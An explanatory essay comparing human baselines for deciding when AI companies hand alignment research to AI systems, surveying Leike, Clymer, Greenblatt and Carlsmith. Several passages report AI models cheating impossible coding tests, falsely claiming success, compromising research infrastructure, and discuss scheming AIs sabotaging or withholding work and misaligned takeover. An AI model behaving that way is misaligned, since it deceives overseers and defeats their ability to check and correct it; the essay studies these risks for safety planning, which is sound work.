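# Which human baseline should govern decisions to hand research to AI systems

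## What a human baseline is and what it means to hand over research

A human baseline is the human performance with which evaluators compare an AI system's performance on the same work. When a company announces that a model has reached "human level" at something, it is comparing the model with some baseline, which may be a typical member of the public, a working professional, the strongest specialist in the field or the whole staff of a laboratory. The choice of baseline matters much more for research than for a translation tool, because AI companies intend to hand over much of their research to AI systems, including the research meant to keep those systems safe.

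Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Researchers train models not to deceive or flatter, build tests that provoke bad behaviour, examine what goes on inside a model, and judge whether the results justify releasing it. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, from the news site Transformer, explains that alignment concerns a system's motives rather than its skill, so an aligned system may try to follow its instructions and fail because it isn't capable enough.

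Transformer estimates that the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk grew from about 100, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, to only about 600 by 2025. Developers expect AI to do much of this work, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* If AI speeds up work on making AI more capable while work on making it safe still depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans will probably run out of time.

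OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, announced in 2023 that it would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Asked what that meant in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who co-led the team, said they wanted to offload as many of their own tasks as possible to the system. He expected its skills to differ from anyone's, with some far beyond human ability. Defining the system by its tasks was sensible, but it doesn't specify which human "human-level" refers to.

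### From assistant to handoff

Companies give work to AI by degrees. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) splits the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates the AI's part in each from 0 (none) to 5 (autonomous). At levels 1 and 2, the AI assists by looking things up, polishing a draft or speeding up part of a job, while a person directs and reviews everything. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff worked this way until about 2025, copying snippets of code from a chatbot into a text editor.

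Levels 3 and 4 cover supervised tasks. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of a job under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the job from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, rate the company's research and development on this scale. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that 26% of the work was at level 4. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that this share had been below 1% in February 2026, and that by August more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none had reached level 5.

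People defer to an AI when they act on its judgement without being able to check it. Deference can be partial, and in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt describes deferring task by task. For example, a company might rely on its AI for everything except strategic choices, which people would keep making until a later system could make them well. Under full deference, the AI would do nearly everything, including building its own successors. Some researchers have worked out in detail how a company might reach full deference.

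A handoff gives AI systems primary responsibility for research, so that people no longer check most of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe and criticise a common plan for doing this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Under this plan, developers confirm that their agents are not working against them, give them a growing share of the research, and hand over primary responsibility once the agents "outperform humans at all relevant alignment tasks". The plan does not specify which humans the agents must outperform.

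A high score also does not imply a handoff. Carlsmith focuses on AI that does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts, and points out that people could keep checking such a system's work as it appeared and step in only when they found a problem. A handoff can also happen without a high score. In the later stages of automation that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, agents propose the research directions and increasingly draft the safety assessments, while people act like a funder reading the results of a grant. Someone who approves work without being able to assess it is already deferring to the AI, even if the AI is no better than an average researcher, and even though Epoch AI's scale would still record level 4.

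### Four baselines and what each must specify

The median baseline is the performance of the middle person in a group, which must be specified because the median adult is a very different standard from the median alignment researcher. The expert baseline is the performance of people who do the work professionally, including the mediocre ones. The best-human baseline is the performance of the strongest people in the field, which can mean the one person who is best overall or whoever is best at each task. The whole-team baseline is what an entire research group or company staff achieves together, including by checking one another's work. Those checks may be most of what makes research reliable. Jacob Pfau, in the discussion of *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, attributes the trustworthiness of human science to groups that work separately, make different mistakes and criticise each other,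 and little of it to any individual's judgement.

These baselines can be far apart. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, used published test scores to place groups of people on the same scale as AI models. Average people scored 0.55, experts in the relevant field 2.54 and top performers 4.53, so the gap between experts and top performers was as large as the gap between average people and experts. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data but long since overtaken, scored 2.81, which is above the experts but far below the top performers. These figures are rough, since the scores for most of the human groups rest on two to four data points each.

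Even a baseline with a clear name is incomplete without four details. One is the population. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two results for experts on it: 81% for the group that the test's authors tried, and 70% for a group that OpenAI recruited. An AI that scores 75% is therefore better than experts or worse than experts, depending on who did the recruiting. People with doctoral training in other subjects managed 22%. (How to sample baseliners, the people who sit such tests for comparison, is a subject of its own.)

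A baseline also needs a time limit. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and measures how much faster the model can make the code run. Claude Mythos Preview reached a speedup of about 52 times in April 2026, and Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This baseline includes a time limit, but it covers only one working day. A researcher with a month would presumably get further, and a company deciding whether to give the AI a month-long project needs the month-long figure.

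The tools people are allowed to use matter as much. On FrontierMath, a set of research-grade mathematics problems, teams of specialists and exceptional undergraduates solved 35% between them in four and a half hours with internet access. They would probably have solved fewer without it. It is harder to decide whether the baseline should include AI. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code by hand for about five months. The baseline for that person's job could be the person alone, working in a way that nobody at the company does any more, or the person with last year's model. The first comparison shows what the AI can do, but the second is closer to the choice a research manager faces.

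The last detail is how tasks are combined, which can reverse a ranking. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran its analysis on all 38 of its tests, average people ranked above experts. This happened because average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people and have been hard for AI, while experts had taken difficult science tests. The lab restored a plausible ranking by dropping 8 of the tests.

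### Three researchers and one AI

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can matter, even with perfect data and no cheating. Three researchers and an AI each do three research tasks, marked out of 100.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Researcher B | 50 | 85 | 45 | 60 |
| Researcher C | 55 | 50 | 80 | 61.7 |
| AI | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
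| Median score on each task | 55 | 50 | 50 | 51.7 |
| Best score on each task | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85 |

The AI beats the median on every task, so it could truthfully be described as better than the typical researcher. It could also be described as better than the best researcher, because its average is higher than that of C, who has the highest average of the three at about 62. But the best person on each task still beats the AI, so it is also true that the AI has yet to match the best human performance on any task.

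Each of these statements suits a different decision. A laboratory that can add one worker, who must do all three tasks, should prefer the AI to any of the three people. A laboratory that already employs A, B and C and gives each task to whoever does it best scores 90, 85 and 80, so handing any task to the AI would lower the quality of its work. It might still want the AI for speed, or because A is busy. If the three researchers also read each other's drafts, the team could score above the bottom row of the table, in which case even the best-human baseline understates what the laboratory would be giving up.

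The averages also depend on the choice to weight the three tasks equally. If task 1 carries more than five ninths of the total weight, and tasks 2 and 3 share the rest evenly, Researcher A scores higher than the AI. The comparison also changes if work is useless below a mark of 75, as an argument for a system's safety might be. The AI then produces nothing useful, while each researcher produces one useful result and together they cover all three tasks. "The median" is ambiguous too, because the middle researcher averages 60, but the median scores on the three tasks average 51.7, which is lower than any researcher's average.

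A real test gave a similar result. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own office. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Ability, trust and error

People often use a human baseline to judge whether an AI can do the work, whether it can be trusted to try, and whether anyone would catch its mistakes. A score directly measures only ability. It is easy to assume that an AI described as "as good as an expert" also meets the other two conditions, because all three tend to occur together in human experts. An employer who hires a respected scientist gets skill, some assurance of good faith, and mistakes of a kind that other scientists have learned to look for.

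Carlsmith distinguishes three reasons people might fail to get good research from an AI system. The system may be incapable of research at the level of the best experts. It may be capable but scheming, which means covertly pursuing an aim of its own, and so sabotage its results or withhold its best work. Or it may be capable and not scheming, but people may be unable to tell its good research from bad. Similarly, the aim of Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, involves both capability and trust. Transformer quotes him as wanting a model that is as good at the work as his colleagues and that they "trust more than ourselves" to do it well. There are many tests of capability, but the researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for this kind of trust and no agreement on what would be good enough.

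Trying is a less demanding standard than it sounds, and models have failed to meet it even without scheming. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from spring 2026 on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A baseline made of solvable tasks would not have revealed either behavior.

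Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones, even when the AI is honest. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are disproportionately the ones that judges miss. Some will also be errors that no human reviewer expects. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model it is testing. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If ten papers each have an independent one-in-ten chance of being mistaken, the chance that all ten are mistaken is one in ten billion, but it rises to one in ten if they all rest on a single assumption with a one-in-ten chance of being false. Comparing the AI with a person on one paper at a time would not reveal this correlation. *Automation collapse* concludes that if developers rely on testing to validate alignment methods produced by AI, people will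 still have to do the work of assuring safety, much as they would for methods written by people.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much this matters depends on the task. A crisp task has a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem or raising a score. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues mention recognising a bus in a picture, which is hard to define but easy to check. They worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

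Alignment research contains both crisp and fuzzy tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents the crisp task of reducing ten failures, including deception and flattery, that public benchmarks can already measure. Deciding whether such measurements show that a system is safe is a fuzzy task. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about the work in between. He thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and he would use AI for a great deal of that before relying on it for the parts that can only be checked by thinking hard. Bowkis and colleagues are less sure that crisp and fuzzy work can be separated so neatly. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model seems to have a crisp task, but it must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test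 and how to interpret the results.

Human baselines come mostly from clearly specified tasks, because these are easy to score. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing what to work on. The essay *benchmarking real work* suggests why such scores overstate AI systems' abilities: tasks with a clear measure of success also make good training material, so models are strongest on the tasks that benchmarks tend to include.

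For a fuzzy task, evaluators need judges before they can set a human baseline, and those judges may share the experts' mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and then Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have set a very high human baseline, but they would probably have marked down any machine that doubted the aether.

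## The case for the ordinary working researcher as the standard

A manager deciding whether to give a project to an AI is usually comparing the AI with whoever would otherwise do the project. The best scientist alive is busy and rarely an option. In a small field, the alternative is often a fairly ordinary researcher, or nobody. If the AI would do the work better than that person, or do work that would otherwise go undone, the manager seems to have good reason to use it. This replacement argument relies on a comparison similar to the one that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, named in *The Best Available Human Standard*.

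In safety research, waiting for a better AI also has a cost. Suppose a company has ten safety researchers and forty safety projects worth doing, and the researchers can finish ten this year. An AI of middling ability takes on the other thirty and makes a mess of ten, which still leaves twenty useful results that nobody would otherwise have produced. If the company instead waits a year for an AI that matches its best researcher, it loses those twenty results. Meanwhile its capability researchers, who work on making AI more powerful and face no such rule, spend the year using the AI that the safety team turned down. (The sum works only if somebody can tell which ten projects went wrong.)

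The computers would also stay in use while the safety team waited. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work with its Astra models for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power assigned to those models fell by 59% in the following week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the fall. Carlsmith concedes, in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, that alignment might need only a little human labour, in which case waiting would do little harm, but he doesn't want to rely on that.

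The replacement argument supports the ordinary researcher as the standard only when an ordinary researcher would otherwise do the job. The standard is much higher when the job would otherwise go to the field's leading expert. Jan Leike and Joshua Clymer both based plans for alignment research on this kind of comparison, and neither used the median researcher as the standard.

### Leike's minimal viable product

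In 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a startup term for the simplest version of a product that is worth having. A complete solution to alignment might be beyond human researchers, but they could build an AI aligned well enough to speed up alignment research and use it to align more capable systems. Leike thought this AI would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster, try more things in parallel and offer people many ideas to choose from.

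That shows developers how much ability they can do without, but it sets no minimum. Carlsmith later used the term "alignment MVP" for a higher target, AI that at least matches top human experts. Two people who both support an alignment MVP may therefore have quite different systems in mind.

Leike's main reason was a shortage of people. His field had more promising projects than researchers to pursue them, and automation would let an organisation turn money into progress by buying computing power. To the worry that people could not judge the AI's proposals, he replied that if people with AI assistance can't recognise a good alignment proposal, they will also struggle to adopt good proposals from other people. This is a fair point, but someone reviewing a colleague's proposal has more evidence than the proposal itself. They may have known for years how that colleague works and where he tends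 to go wrong.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *A minimal viable product for alignment* wrote that getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing alignment research directly. The commenter still wanted people to do the research in advance, because delegation could fail in many ways.

Leike recognized that an AI able to do alignment research would probably speed up the rest of AI research too. He told AXRP in 2023 that alignment would gain more if both communities benefited equally, because it is the smaller one. This is true if "equally" means the same number of AI workers, but not if it means the same proportional increase in output. With 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capability researchers, giving each group 10,000 AI workers would change the ratio from one to ten to almost one to one, while increasing each group's output a hundredfold would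 leave the ratio unchanged. The result depends on how a company divides its computing power.

### OpenAI's "roughly human-level" researcher

OpenAI made a public promise about that division in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and committed 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It would first build the roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work.

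Leike made the replacement argument to AXRP, saying that "the real replacement is hiring more humans, which doesn't scale that well." For the same reason, he was willing to accept an inefficient system. A chatbot that lost some of its ability to safety training would struggle to compete for customers, but an automated alignment researcher only has to be useful to the people who run it.

He wanted the AI to take over 99% or 99.9% of the team's tasks because output rises steeply as automation approaches 100%. If the AI's share of the work takes up no human time, the same people can do ten times as much when 90% of their work is automated, a hundred times as much at 99%, and a thousand times as much at 99.9%. But these gains shrink quickly once people have to check the results. If checking takes 9% of the time the original work took, a team with 99% automation still spends 10% of its old hours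 on each project, and the gain falls from a hundredfold to tenfold.

The team never got far enough to try this. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen sources who said the team never received close to the promised share and OpenAI's leadership repeatedly rejected its requests for more chips. One source said nobody had specified whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the end. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team, reassigning its roughly 25 remaining members. The team had published some research, including a method for having a weaker model control a stronger one.

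Nobody built the system, so we can learn little from this history about whether a human-level AI would be good enough for alignment research. But it counts against the replacement argument's assumption that AI labour will be plentiful where human labour is scarce, because AI labour is plentiful only for teams that get the computers.

OpenAI still has a similar goal. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and expects such a system to be able to do alignment research as well. An intern is a lower baseline than an ordinary researcher. (Company safety policies have used an entry-level researcher as a threshold too, but as an alarm threshold, at which stronger safeguards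 become due.)

Leike has since become more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that the problem increasingly looks solvable, although he lists warning signs from earlier models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat on coding tests.

### Clymer on passing the buck

In 2025, Joshua Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research, worked out how a company might hand research over to AI agents. He calls this "passing the buck" and considers it complete once human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety. He imagines agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, which is 5,000 working days of output and far more than anyone could check.

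Clymer sets out three strategies. In a one-time handoff, people give a single AI system all the remaining work of making superintelligence safe. In an iterated handoff, the first system only has to produce a more capable successor that deserves the same trust, and the successor can then do the same. The third strategy is deference to an AI advisor, in which people ask a system whether to hand the work to it, and it may run experiments before answering. Clymer compares these to a chief executive who can hire an experienced manager, hire a recruiter to find one, or ask a credible friend who thinks they would suit the job. He would ideally combine the strategies.

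Each strategy calls for different skills. A system that builds a successor must be good at spotting hidden faults in an AI more capable than itself, and an advisor must be good at judging its own limits. A baseline from ordinary research projects would measure neither skill very well. Iteration also risks letting small faults grow with each successor. Clymer suggests that alignment might behave like a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a gentle push, but he says he doesn't know whether it does.

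Clymer requires agents to be more capable than the people they replace on every dimension that bears on the task they take over. To test this, a company would work with the agents for several months, try hard to make them fail, and perhaps train a version without any safety research from 2024 to see whether it could rediscover the results. The people being replaced are an AI company's research staff, so the bar is already above the ordinary researcher in the wider field. Clymer sets it higher elsewhere, writing in reply to a critic that developers must show that their models are as skilled as top human experts. In *Training AI to do alignment research*, Clymer (2025) wants agents that can improve their beliefs "as well as the best humans can". He sometimes asks agents to match people and sometimes to beat them, but he never proposes a median standard.

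Clymer sets a separate test for trustworthiness, which requires the agents to be more trustworthy than the people they replace. He considers agents trustworthy if they are about as safe as they appear and will stay that way until the task is finished. People at AI companies partly try to do their jobs well and partly seek their colleagues' approval, and Clymer would accept agents that flatter a little, provided they report their findings as faithfully as top human experts do. But he would check AI agents much more strictly than people, because there is far more experience of how people behave. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify than skill.

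Clymer compares a handoff with continued human oversight and deliberately leaves open how dangerous either would be. A commenter on *Training AI to do alignment research* objected that most groups of people would probably fail if asked to solve alignment. If so, an AI that performs as well as they do would fail too. For a company that must choose between the AI and the people, this is no reason to prefer the people, but it is a reason to look for a third option, such as slowing down. OpenAI did this in July 2026, when it paused a type of training on its latest models for two weeks after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

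### Adding a worker and removing a supervisor

The replacement argument works best for tasks that people can check and redo. If an AI writes the code for an experiment and the code fails, the laboratory loses an afternoon and some computing power. AI may also do such tasks very well. Anthropic reports that in the trial by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Even new models can be open to correction. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike's argument that developers can adjust their safeguards a little with each new model. A handoff is harder to undo because the people who would have noticed the problem are no longer checking the work.

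An AI that joins a human team can be useful even if it is worse than an ordinary researcher. One commenter on *Training AI to do alignment research* estimated that AI able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but without any interesting ideas, could speed up safety work five to ten times if it was cheap and fast enough. Another replied that such tasks would have to make up more than 90% of the work, since people also need time to explain what they want and understand what the AI did. The second commenter is right about the tenfold figure, because a tenfold gain requires 90% automation even when explaining and checking take no time. Their main disagreement is about how much of alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, which comparing the AI with an ordinary researcher on those experiments would not settle.

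OpenAI estimates that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs this much steering can be a valuable assistant but a poor replacement for the person who steers it.

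By the time a company considers a handoff, the AI is already doing most of the work, and the company is deciding whether to stop supervising it. If it decides against the handoff, it still has the AI's labour, but the work is slower and people check it. The argument that nobody else would do the work is therefore much weaker. The relevant comparison is now with the supervisors, including their ability to catch the AI's mistakes, rather than with the researcher who would have written the code.

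A laboratory can safely employ an ordinary researcher partly because better researchers read her drafts. If AI replaces those readers too, matching her ability is no longer enough. Clymer compares whole systems, with and without human oversight, but simplifies the comparison by assuming that one agent replaces each person and nothing else changes. He also requires that the agents' failures be no more closely linked than human failures are, which no test of individual skill would measure. Thousands of copies of one model would probably not meet that condition.

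Replacing a staff may also require AI to handle much longer projects than helping it does. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* cites a forecasting model in which AI that could replace an AI company's programmers would have to handle tasks that take 130 years of human work, 50 times as long as the programmers' average task of 2.6 years.

### Whether quantity can make up for quality

The replacement argument is also weaker in fields that advance mainly through a few exceptional people. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea about gravity to general relativity, and a thousand average physicists probably would not have got there sooner. Alignment may be a similar field. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* attributed the small size of OpenAI's alignment team to a lack of great researchers to hire, and reported finding very little research that addressed the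 core difficulties. If that diagnosis is right, AI labour is attractive because exceptional people are scarce, and adding more ordinary researchers, human or AI, would not relieve that shortage.

Supporters can reply that enough ordinary attempts will include some exceptional ones. Leike wondered in 2022 what the best of a hundred alignment ideas from a future model would look like, and then the best of a million. Suppose one in twenty of an exceptional researcher's ideas is good, but only one in a thousand of an AI's. An AI that produces 5,000 ideas would have five good ones on average, as many as the researcher would have in a hundred, and an over 99% chance of at least one.

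Someone still has to pick out the good ideas. A reviewer who recognises every good idea but also approves 1% of the bad ones would approve five good ideas and about one bad one from the exceptional researcher's hundred. From the AI's 5,000, the same reviewer would approve five good ideas and about fifty bad ones. A second reviewer who makes equally rare but unrelated mistakes would cut the fifty to fewer than one on average, and on a crisp task an experiment can serve as that second reviewer. On a fuzzy task, the second reviewer will often make the same mistakes as the first, so most of the fifty will remain.

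Human researchers have already had this problem. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* describes how many newcomers entered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They could explain 40 to 60% of some behaviour and get impressive-looking results, though the part that mattered may have been in the last 1%. The field recovered, partly because other researchers objected. AI could increase the number of such papers much faster than the number of people able to challenge them.

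Quantity also helps only when the work can be divided. A thousand agents can run a thousand separate experiments, but they may all get stuck on the same theoretical problem if everything else depends on solving it. Speed is more useful for that kind of problem. Clymer estimates that agents working ten times as fast as people could do five years of research in six months. They would still have to wait for some experiments, since large training runs usually take months, as Leike pointed out on AXRP. Neither speed nor quantity will help if the AI can't come up with the idea the problem requires.

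Leike currently hopes to use an AI slightly short of superintelligence to put thousands of researcher-years into alignment within a few months, according to a post from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reposted under the title *Jan Leike*. The post calls this the best hope, but only if there is a "golden middle" in which an AI is simple enough to align fully and smart enough to do useful work on superintelligence. An AI at the level of an ordinary researcher would probably meet the first condition more easily than the second.

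## The case for the best human experts as the standard

Ryan Greenblatt would place this middle ground at about the level of top human experts. In February 2026 he published a proposal through Redwood Research for how an AI company might reach full deference, with its AIs also handling dangers from rival projects and setting strategy. The proposal is for a company in a hurry, with competitors close behind. He thinks deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and more time for safety work would be far better, but a rushed company may have no better option.

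Greenblatt's target is an AI that is competitive with top human experts in safety research in capabilities, wisdom and judgement. Wisdom here roughly means the ability to form sound beliefs about questions where the world gives little feedback. The AI may need to be especially good at alignment research, philosophy, noticing important considerations and making strategic decisions under uncertainty. Most of these tasks are fuzzy, so an AI could excel at coding and mathematics and still fall short. It also has to apply its abilities about as fully as people apply theirs.

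For trustworthiness, Greenblatt's standard is that handing the work to the AI should be as acceptable as having a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers do it. He suggests imagining a diverse set of emulated human minds, which are copied from people's brains and run on computers. He mostly assumes that the company has already dealt with scheming by other means. That is a large assumption, because he thinks scheming would probably account for most of the remaining risk at a careful company with months to prepare.

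The AI would have to keep up this standard over far more work than any human expert does. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies running at perhaps fifty times human speed for months. At that speed, one copy does twelve and a half years of work in three months, and 10,000 copies do 125,000 years of it. The roughly 600 people who worked full time on catastrophic AI risk in 2025 would need about two centuries to do as much. One disastrous misjudgement in a thousand years of work would be an excellent record for a human expert, but 10,000 copies of an AI with the same record would make about 125 in those three months.

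Greenblatt nevertheless guesses that the hardest part is safely matching top experts over a period such as a month, and that extending this to a decade is easier. An AI that stays reliable for several years' worth of work could use some of that work to make itself reliable for longer.

### The Basin of Good Deference

That guess relies on what Greenblatt calls the Basin of Good Deference. People first build an AI that is flawed but reasonably well aligned, wise and competent, and give it the job of building its successor. The AI puts some of its effort into making the successor better aligned and wiser than itself, as well as more capable. If it succeeds, the successor is better placed to do the same for the next generation, and the original flaws shrink. An AI is in the basin if it would continue this improvement without causing a catastrophe.

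The idea extends an older one about corrigible AI, which accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. A sufficiently corrigible AI would help those people make it more corrigible. Greenblatt requires more than corrigibility, because an obedient AI with poor judgement could still build a dangerous successor by mistake. It could also take too long over alignment, since the AIs have to stay capable enough to deal with rival projects.

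Two AIs with the same test results could lead to very different successors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both start with the same flaws, but each new generation has 80% as many flaws as the last in one line and 110% as many in the other. After ten generations, the first line has about 11% as many flaws as it started with, and the second has about 2.6 times as many. A comparison with human experts measures only the starting point and gives little information about the rate at which flaws shrink or grow, since no human expert has ever built a wiser version of herself. Greenblatt therefore wants evaluators to look at how well the AIs would improve later deference, and not only at how good they are now.

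Clymer said he didn't know whether alignment behaves like a ball that rolls back to the centre of a bowl. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like his basin exists, but unsure how it works, and he thinks it may be very hard to reach. Staying in it also takes effort, which might be negligible or ten times the effort that goes into making the AIs more capable. Given a good start, he puts the AIs' chance of managing the risks at over 90% (he adds a question mark), even if they have only about a month's lead, but most of the uncertainty is about whether they get that good start.

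### Why not wait for something smarter

Greenblatt argues that a company should first defer to an AI only slightly above the minimum capability the job requires. This favors an AI at the level of top experts, if that is good enough, over a more capable one. More capable AIs are more likely to scheme and better at hiding it. Their work is also harder for people to oversee, which makes it harder to train the AIs to do well on tasks that nobody can check. And if an AI turns out to be untrustworthy, or somebody steals it, a weaker one will probably do less damage.

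He would therefore not begin with AIs that are qualitatively more capable than top human experts. This limit applies only to how well an AI thinks, so one that thinks no better than an expert might still run more than thirty times as fast, in many copies, and get through far more work than any human staff. Top-expert ability is roughly both the minimum and the maximum in his proposal. An AI well below that level would probably lack the judgement to manage the situation, and one well above it would be needlessly hard to trust.

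A smarter AI would finish sooner, perhaps working 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times. Greenblatt replies that people will first need at least a few months to make deference safe, and that a smarter AI wouldn't shorten this preparation. Suppose the preparation takes three months and leaves work that would take people five years. An AI working at 20 times human speed would finish it in another three months, and one working at 500 times human speed would finish it in about four days. The faster AI only halves the total, from six months to about three. Those three months could still matter a great deal to a company with a rival four months behind. But once the company has deferred to the slower AI, that AI can work out whether to build a faster one, and do so much more quickly than people could.

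Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen later turned this argument into a rule for when to pause. According to *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of their plan, a company should by default pause when its AI reaches "Min-H", the lowest level of general ability from which a handoff could work. It would spend the pause aligning the AI and repairing particular weak skills, without raising its general ability. The company might go past Min-H if it had reliable ways to prevent scheming in stronger AIs, or if safety research was limited by the AI's ability rather than by people's understanding of its results. The definition of Min-H includes no human baseline, so "top human experts" is in effect an estimate of where Min-H lies.

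The plan assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. Even so, it describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably its most likely outcome. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do worse. They think companies will keep increasing capabilities after they should have stopped, and then hand over to AIs without ever deciding to, as people become too slow to follow what the AIs are doing.

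There may also be no capability level high enough for a company to defer to an AI but low enough that the AI isn't far beyond human level. Human experts can learn a lot from few examples. If an AI needs the same ability before a company can defer to it, it could apply that ability to far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and it would soon be far beyond human level in many fields. Greenblatt guesses that AIs can make up for less efficient learning by using more data, but he isn't confident of this, and he says the doubt makes deference look substantially less attractive.

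A more pessimistic argument has the same consequence. Carlsmith has encountered the view that any AI able to do serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default, and he links versions of it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On this view, such science requires a mind to keep asking what it is really trying to do, and an AI that asks this may discover aims that conflict with people's. If so, the minimum useful level of capability is already above the maximum safe level. Carlsmith points out that the view implies strong predictions about how much science people will get from AIs that don't scheme, so evidence for or against it should emerge as AIs improve.

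### Carlsmith's comparison with people working alone

Carlsmith had arrived at the same level a year earlier by a different argument. His 2025 essay compares two ways of getting to an aligned superintelligence. Human researchers could do all the alignment work themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP, which he defines as an AI that safely matches top experts on every part of the work. An aligned superintelligence could itself do alignment research, so an alignment MVP can't be harder to build. If people could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could therefore also build an alignment MVP first and then have its help with the rest. There may also be cases in which only the second way works.

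The argument works only if the standard is high. An AI that matches the best experts can take over their work without any loss of quality, so the company does at least as well as it would have with people alone, and much sooner. With an AI at the level of an ordinary researcher, the company would be trading quality for speed and would have to work out whether that was worthwhile.

A high standard still doesn't guarantee success. Carlsmith concedes that an AI that only matches top experts speeds up research but adds no deeper advantage. If the problem is beyond those experts, the company may have to give up on superintelligence or look for a way to enhance human researchers.

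He thinks somebody will probably have an AI capable of top-level alignment research before any AI escapes human control, because an AI capable of escaping would probably also be capable of that research. He worries more about whether people can get it to do the research well, which depends a great deal on whether they can judge the results.

This is why Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. Some research produces a clear score, as when researchers measure how often a model flatters its users. In ordinary science, people have to interpret the results, but they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research they can do neither, and have to rely on thinking and arguing. Examples include an overall strategy for AI safety and at least part of any argument that a particular system is safe. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough,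 but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

People have a much weaker record of judging conceptual research, and experts in philosophy and futurism go on disagreeing for a very long time. Carlsmith observes that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right. A company could therefore find the philosophers whose arguments other philosophers respect most and test whether an AI argues as well as they do. But it still wouldn't know whose conclusions to act on when it has to decide whether to release a system.

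Carlsmith hopes that AIs doing research people can check will also improve how people check the rest. For example, a company could keep some recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields, who couldn't judge string theory on their own, would then try to recover those results with the AI's help, perhaps by listening to two copies of it debate. If they succeeded, the company would have some evidence that debate helps people judge work beyond their own expertise. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether debate helps readers find them. AIs already good at experimental research could design and run many such tests.

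These tests all have known answers. Someone has to understand a mistake to plant it, so a mistake that every expert makes would never appear in the test. The experiments could therefore show that a method of checking brings less expert people up to the level of experts, but could not easily show that it corrects the experts. That may be enough for Carlsmith to begin with, since he wants to reach the level of top experts before going beyond it.

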